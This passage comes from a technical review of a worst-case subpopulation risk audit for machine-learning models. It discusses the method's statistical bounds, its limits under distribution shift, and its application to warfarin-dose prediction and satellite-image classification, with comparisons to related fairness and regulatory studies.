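Li and colleagues checked the plug-in estimate against a known answer. They simulated a classifier that does badly on the 5% of cases where one attribute exceeds 1.645, used that attribute as Z, and set α to 30%. Over 40 runs at each sample size, from 1,000 to 256,000 cases, the estimates converged towards the true value of 0.647. This is reassuring, but the setting was easy, with a single continuous attribute and a large subpopulation. The simulation also did not test how often the confidence interval contains the true value.

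The extended version also proves finite-sample bounds for the debiased estimate, similar in form to Theorems 1 and 2. These bounds are no tighter, and the factor on misspecification doubles from 1/α to 2/α, so the benefit of debiasing appears only in the central limit theorem.

Another addition is a bound for losses that have no maximum. Cross-entropy, the loss in the satellite-image audit, can be arbitrarily large when a model gives the right class a probability near zero. The new bound instead requires the loss to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve. But it also requires the regression class to be convex and to contain the true risk, so it doesn't apply when the class is misspecified.

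### Finding a bad group is easier than ruling one out

A poor regression makes the debiased estimate too low, apart from sampling noise, and an auditor can turn this into a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the regression. Let S be the set of cases flagged by a rule that uses only Z and that the auditor fitted on other data. If S makes up exactly α of the population, then

E[loss | S] = E[μ(Z) | S] ≤ W_α.

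The equality holds because the rule flags cases without using their losses, and the inequality holds because S is one of the subpopulations that W_α covers. The result still holds if S is somewhat larger than α, because W_α never increases as α grows. A cautious auditor can therefore flag slightly too many cases.

Suppose the rule flags 500 of 10,000 held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Here it implies, with 95% confidence, that the true average loss in S is at most about 0.055B below the observed one. If the classifier gets 30% of the flagged cases wrong, its worst-case error rate at 5% is therefore at least 24.5%, even if the regression is completely wrong. A developer who had promised an error rate below 20% on every such subpopulation would have to conclude that the model fails.

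No comparable argument works in the other direction. Suppose one classifier errs at random on 10% of cases of every kind, and another always errs on a tenth of the values of Z, scattered so finely that neighbouring values don't help predict where the errors fall. At α = 5%, the worst-case error rate is 10% for the first classifier and 100% for the second. If every value of Z occurs only once in the evaluation data, the two audits look the same. Only an assumption that similar cases have similar risks can separate them, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

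When losses can't be negative, W_α is at most the overall average loss divided by α, a crude bound that requires no regression. For example, a classifier with an overall error rate of 0.5% can't have an error rate above 10% on any subpopulation that makes up 5% of the population. For a classifier with a 10% overall error rate, the same formula gives 200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

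Certifying performance on groups named in advance takes much less data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study selective predictors, which answer when they are confident and otherwise abstain. They use an exact binomial test to certify that a predictor's error rate is below 10% on the cases it answers. If the true rate is 5%, one group needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of wrongly certifying. With fifty groups, each needs 450. The gap between the true rate and the limit matters far more than the number of groups. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 cases.

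### Changes the audit doesn't cover

Even a perfect estimate of W_α concerns only one kind of distribution shift. Using the decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), with Z in place of the model's inputs, the change in average loss between the evaluation data and the place of use is

(E_new[μ_old(Z)] − E_old[μ_old(Z)]) + E_new[μ_new(Z) − μ_old(Z)].

The first part comes from a different mix of cases, and the second from a different loss on the same kinds of cases. W_α limits E_new[μ_old(Z)] as long as no kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common, but it doesn't limit the second part. If every group's risk in the five-group example rose by 4 after deployment, the average over everyone would be 6.4, which is higher than 5.5, the audit's worst case for any fifth of the data.

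The audit also can't cover values of Z that never occur in the evaluation data, because it can increase a value's share of the data by a factor of at most 1/α, and a share of zero stays zero. An audit on adult patients, for example, can't cover children. Likewise, if Z includes the year, the audit's guarantee doesn't extend to the later satellite images on which Li and colleagues test their models. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the problem isn't limited to this method. When two populations don't overlap, the usual measure of how much the relation between inputs and labels has changed is not well defined, so it can't be estimated.

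Some of the best evidence on how often the method's uncovered kind of change occurs in tabular data (rows of recorded attributes, such as census or medical records) comes from a 2023 paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, including Namkoong. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* examined models moved between American states, between cities and between years. Among 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, it attributed 80% of the drops mainly to a change in how labels depend on inputs, known as a Y|X-shift. Elsewhere, the paper reports that this change explains over half the drop in 87.2% of pairs.

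Liu and colleagues divided up each drop in accuracy using the method of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares the two populations on kinds of cases common in both. An income model moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points of accuracy, 89% of it from Y|X-shift, a change in how the outcome depends on the recorded variables. A taxi model moved from New York to Bogotá lost 16.1 points, all of it from Y|X-shift. Liu and colleagues suspect missing variables. People with the same education and occupation may earn different incomes in two places because of local economic conditions that the data don't record.

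These results should worry an auditor who wants to clear a model for use somewhere new, but they don't apply equally to every deployment. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five popular datasets and tested them on the smallest, the models did nearly as well as ones fitted to the smallest group, which suggests the relation between inputs and labels was similar in both. In their one natural comparison across time, on public health coverage in 2010 and 2017, Y|X-shift explained only 13% of a 6.4-point drop in performance. W_α looks more trustworthy when the mix of people in one place changes than when the model is moved to another place.

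A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised August 2025), reaches the same overall result on more data. Across 8 datasets and 172 pairs of populations, Y|X-shifts were again the most prevalent, and models trained to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. The same research group extended its own testbed, so this is weaker confirmation than an independent study would be.

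*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a separate collection of 15 prediction tasks, links drops in performance to changes in the mix of labels, which an audit might handle better because the auditor can include the label in Z. The two findings are compatible, since a change in how labels depend on inputs usually changes the mix of labels too. Including the label helps only if the loss among cases with the same Z, label included, stays the same. An auditor can guarantee that for a fixed model by putting all of X and Y into Z, but then the worst subpopulation is just a collection of the model's mistakes.

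Images are a more favourable case, because people label the same picture in much the same way wherever it was taken. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives this as the reason that changes in the inputs are the main kind of shift in computer vision. Consistent labelling is less reassuring when Z holds only a picture's region, year and cloud cover, because new kinds of building could raise the loss within a region even if everyone agreed on the labels.

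Priye and colleagues show how the uncovered kind of change can undermine a certificate. They tested a system that sorts users' requests by intent, with a target precision of 90%. When they raised the share of requests that fit no category to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data by the known new mix brought it back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. They then left the inputs alone and turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting couldn't help because the inputs hadn't changed. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests answered, and at 10% the system could certify nothing. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Priye and colleagues created these shifts artificially, so the results show how much damage such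 a change can do, but not how often it happens.

The practical remedy is labelled data from where the model will be used. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from there "goes a long way".

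## Reading the results: the drug-dosage and satellite-image audits

Li and colleagues could check their estimate only in their simulation, because nobody knows the true value in the two audits, which use real data. The cases that the simulated classifier handled badly made up only about a sixth of the worst 30%, so the simulation didn't test whether the method can pick out a small group.

### Warfarin doses

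Doctors usually find the right dose of warfarin by trial and error. The audit used the doses they arrived at for 4,788 patients, along with each patient's demographics, genetic markers, medication history and existing conditions. In 2009, an international consortium found that a linear model predicted these doses better on average than neural networks, boosting and several other flexible methods. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the linear model also performed well for the patients it served worst.

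The extended version names the four models Li and colleagues compared: linear regression, ridge regression (which adds a penalty on large coefficients), random forests and XGBoost, a package for boosted trees. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, and Z was the full set of features. The linear model performed about as well as the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%. Li and colleagues say this certifies the linear model, but they never set an acceptable loss, so the audit shows only how it compares with the other three.

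On the worst-case 5% of patients, every model's loss was up to six times its average. Because the loss is the squared error in the square root of the dose, a sixfold loss means a typical error in root dose about two and a half times the usual size. The same error in root dose is about three times as large in milligrams for a patient who needs ten times the dose, so ranking patients by their error in milligrams might pick out different ones.

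The sixfold figure may partly reflect noise. The worst 5% is at most about 240 patients, and the regression had to predict their losses from every recorded feature. Even if every patient's error came from the same bell curve, so that no kind of patient was worse off, the largest 5% of the individual squared errors would average about 5.6 times the overall mean. Ranking patients who weren't used to fit the regression doesn't fully prevent this, because a regression that copied the loss of the most similar patient in the fitting data would give the same ratio on new patients. Boosted trees normally smooth far more than that, so part of the gap is probably real. But the 2021 estimate doesn't correct for the part due to noise, and the extended version repeats the figure without comparing plug-in and debiased estimates.

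### Bad models and unpredictable patients

Even a real sixfold gap might not be the model's fault. With squared error and Z = X, the conditional risk has two parts:

μ(X) = Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − θ(X))²

Here Y is the square root of the correct dose and θ(X) is the model's prediction. The first part is the variation in dose among patients whose records look the same, which no model using those records can remove. The second part is the model's own error. W_α ranks patients by the sum of the two parts, so the worst subpopulation may consist of people whose dose is hard for any model to predict from those records.

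Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, ran into this problem with a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They measured loss as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With few exceptions, patient groups with higher death rates had higher losses. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave every patient the death rate of their age group as their risk would have an average loss of about 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one.

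The loss had almost no relation to how well the model ranked patients within a group. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Patients aged 18 to 29 rarely died, so their AUC is an imprecise estimate, but it was only 0.73, the same as in the oldest group and lower than in every other age group. An auditor looking for the highest loss would probably miss these young patients.

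Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model generally performs unequally when the groups' data differ, which makes fair comparison difficult. They suggest first reweighting the groups to have the same mix of relevant characteristics. This can't help in the Warfarin audit, because Z already contains every recorded feature. A closer equivalent there would be to estimate Var(Y | X) and subtract it, which would require a second difficult regression. The 2021 hospital study tried a similar correction, subtracting the part of the loss that comes from a group's death rate.

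On the Warfarin data, four models had about the same worst-case loss, as one would expect if some patients' doses depend on factors nobody recorded. Alternatively, the dataset may be too small for the flexible models to show an advantage, or each model may fail on different patients, since W_α finds a separate worst group for each model. An auditor could test the last explanation by comparing all four models on the patients whom the linear model serves worst.

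If the cause is unrecorded information, replacing the linear model won't help, but the finding is still useful because doctors could monitor those patients more closely and researchers could look for a measurement that explains the variation. Similarly, in the hospital study, Pfohl and colleagues tried several training methods meant to improve worst-case performance, and with few exceptions, none did better than ordinary training. They recommend collecting more data on the groups concerned, or new features that reduce the noise.

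### Satellite images

The second audit used FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite images that a model must sort into 62 kinds of building or land use. Li and colleagues acted as an analyst who has images from 2002–2013 and must choose a model to use on later images. They ran the audit on 11,483 validation images from that period, then checked the choice against 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

Three of the four models were pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and then trained further on the satellite images. Of these, DenseNet ERM minimised the average loss, while DenseNet IRM added a penalty meant to favour features that work equally well in different settings. DPN-68 had a different architecture from the two DenseNets.

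The fourth model, CLIP WiSE-FT, came from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Without further training, CLIP got only 19.3% of the earlier satellite images right. Training it on the task raised this to 70.2% but cost it much of its robustness to new conditions. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the two networks:

(1 − λ) × original CLIP + λ × CLIP trained on satellite images.

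Li and colleagues set λ to 0.4 because that gave about the same accuracy as the other models. The results were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
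| DenseNet IRM | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

An analyst who went by average loss on the earlier images would choose DenseNet IRM. But CLIP WiSE-FT had a lower worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller, and it did best on the later images. Its advantage was largest in Africa, where every model was least accurate. The mix of images there had changed, with many more of housing in the later years.

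The choice of Z affected the size of the estimates. Li and colleagues first used longitude, latitude, cloud cover, region and year. Adding the true label raised the worst-case loss sharply for every model, because some kinds of land use are much harder to recognise than others. Using only region and year lowered the loss. They also replaced the label with CLIP's numerical encoding of its name, so that similar categories would have similar values, and the models ranked in the same order.

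### The effect of temperature

Li and colleagues adjusted CLIP WiSE-FT's temperature until its average loss matched DenseNet ERM's. A classifier divides its raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes it less confident without changing which class it ranks first. Accuracy stays the same, but the losses can change a great deal. With two classes, tripling the temperature turns odds of 999 to 1 into about 10 to 1. If the confident answer is wrong, its loss falls from 6.9 to 2.4.

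The appendix to the extended version describes rescaling only one model, CLIP WiSE-FT. Before the change, its average loss was 1.6, compared with 2.4–2.8 for the DenseNets, so it would already have been chosen on average loss. DenseNet IRM has the lower average loss only because Li and colleagues raised CLIP WiSE-FT's loss to see whether the worst-case loss would still identify the more robust model.

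Li and colleagues meant the temperature change as a handicap. It does raise the average loss, but it may lower the worst-case loss. They don't state which way they moved the temperature, but their results suggest flatter predictions. If CLIP WiSE-FT has one typical loss when it is right and another when it is wrong, its results on the earlier images and on Africa imply values of about 2.3 and 3.6. These values also predict an average loss of about 2.85 on all the later images, close to the reported 2.84. A loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the correct class a probability of only about 10%, even when it ranked that class first.

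DenseNet ERM is at the other extreme. Assuming its loss on correct answers was close to zero, its mistakes on the earlier images had an average loss of about 7. Li and colleagues write that it is "overly confident when it's incorrect". A large gap in worst-case loss between the two models is therefore unsurprising, even if they make mistakes on the same images.

Worst-case cross-entropy can favor a model that spreads its probability over many classes. A model that gave each of the 62 classes the same probability would have a loss of ln 62, or about 4.13, on every image, and therefore the same worst-case loss at every subpopulation size. That is lower than the losses of all three ImageNet models in Africa, although the model's accuracy would be under 2%.

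The extended version adds two more comparisons, each between an older ImageNet model and a CLIP mixture of similar accuracy. The mixtures use λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.27.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Estimated W at 10% | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-24 | 0.47 | 2.84 | 3.47 | 0.45 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 0.40 | 3.36 |
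| CLIP WiSE-27 | 0.51 | 3.07 | 3.54 | 0.48 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.51 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 0.45 | 3.68 |

Within each pair, the model with the lower worst-case loss is again more accurate on the later images. But of the two older models, ResNet-18 has a much lower worst-case loss than VGG-11 and is less accurate on the later images (0.40 against 0.45). Choosing by accuracy on the earlier images would have correctly picked VGG-11. ResNet-18 does have the lower cross-entropy loss on the later images, so worst-case loss predicted later loss here but not later accuracy.

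Li and colleagues argue that their comparison is, if anything, too favourable to the ImageNet models, because the fitted regression underestimated the extreme losses and did so more for those models. That may well be true of the gap in loss, but the gap could still come from either worse predictions or overconfidence. It would be better to tune each model's temperature on separate data to minimise its average loss, and then compare the worst cases. Another option is to score each answer as right or wrong, which temperature can't affect. Li and colleagues leave this scoring to future work because such losses make the conditional risk harder to estimate.

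CLIP WiSE-FT is more accurate on the later images, by 3 to 5 percentage points overall and 5 to 7 in Africa, but the audit does not show that the worst-case loss was needed to find this advantage. Li and colleagues also chose CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found it robust, including on this dataset, so the audit confirmed a known strength. All three comparisons are between CLIP and ImageNet models, so they provide little evidence about how well the method ranks models of the same kind.

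The audit's guarantee also doesn't extend to the later images. The 2021 theorems don't cover unbounded losses such as cross-entropy, but an auditor could cap the loss at about 6.9 by treating every predicted probability below 0.001 as 0.001.

These results are from 2021. By 2022, the best reported accuracy on the benchmark's worst region had reached 50%, compared with 38% for CLIP WiSE-FT in Africa.

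### Later audits and the uses Li and colleagues propose

No other team appears to have published an audit that uses Li, Namkoong and Xia's own estimator. The closest audit comes from the Johns Hopkins group behind the rival method, working with the US Food and Drug Administration. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) used 60,998 hospital stays to audit a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. They ranked patients by expected loss given 91 characteristics and measured AUC in the share with the highest expected loss. AUC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. They had set 0.944 as the lowest acceptable value, and the model fell below it in subpopulations of about 10% or less, a result much like a certificate α*.

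They then used a rule-finding algorithm to describe the worst 10% as groups that a doctor could recognise. It produced 13 descriptions, nine of which combined more than one characteristic. The lowest AUC, 0.81, was for patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease. Adding training data from that group raised the model's performance on it and on patients overall. This is the best available support for one of the uses Li and colleagues propose, directing data collection and repairs towards cases with high conditional risk.

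Li, Namkoong and Xia also propose using the method to choose between models and to keep brittle ones out of use. The satellite audit illustrates choosing between models, with the weaknesses already described. Neither audit demonstrates keeping brittle models out of use, since neither sets a threshold that a model must meet.

Another proposed use is reporting to regulators, users and business leaders, on the grounds that the measure is easy to explain. But a regulator can't identify who is at risk from W_α alone. In US submissions for medical-imaging AI, companies mostly use subgroup results to label the device, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, and the analyses generally require knowing the important groups beforehand.

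Other methods fit that practice better. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives statistical guarantees for each group in a collection, which can be infinite. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, on 6,781 people and 58 combinations of race, gender and age. Their method flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. A court could act on a list of flagged groups more easily than on a worst-case average.

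Regulators would also need to know where a result applies. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) applies a different measure to groups chosen in advance, and the scores ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals. It recommends repeating the audit at every hospital that uses a model. For a high-risk group, it suggests collecting more data, applying a temporary statistical adjustment or restricting the model's use.

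Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too conservative when Z has a natural geometry, such as location on a map. The worst 5% of images could be scattered across several continents, while a real change in demand might affect one country or coastline. They suggest building this geometry into the definition of a subpopulation.

Li, Namkoong and Xia also admit that the method does not account for the difference in power between the people who deploy a system and the people subject to it. The auditor chooses the attributes, the subpopulation size and the acceptable loss, and the procedure gives patients or residents of a mapped region no say in these choices.
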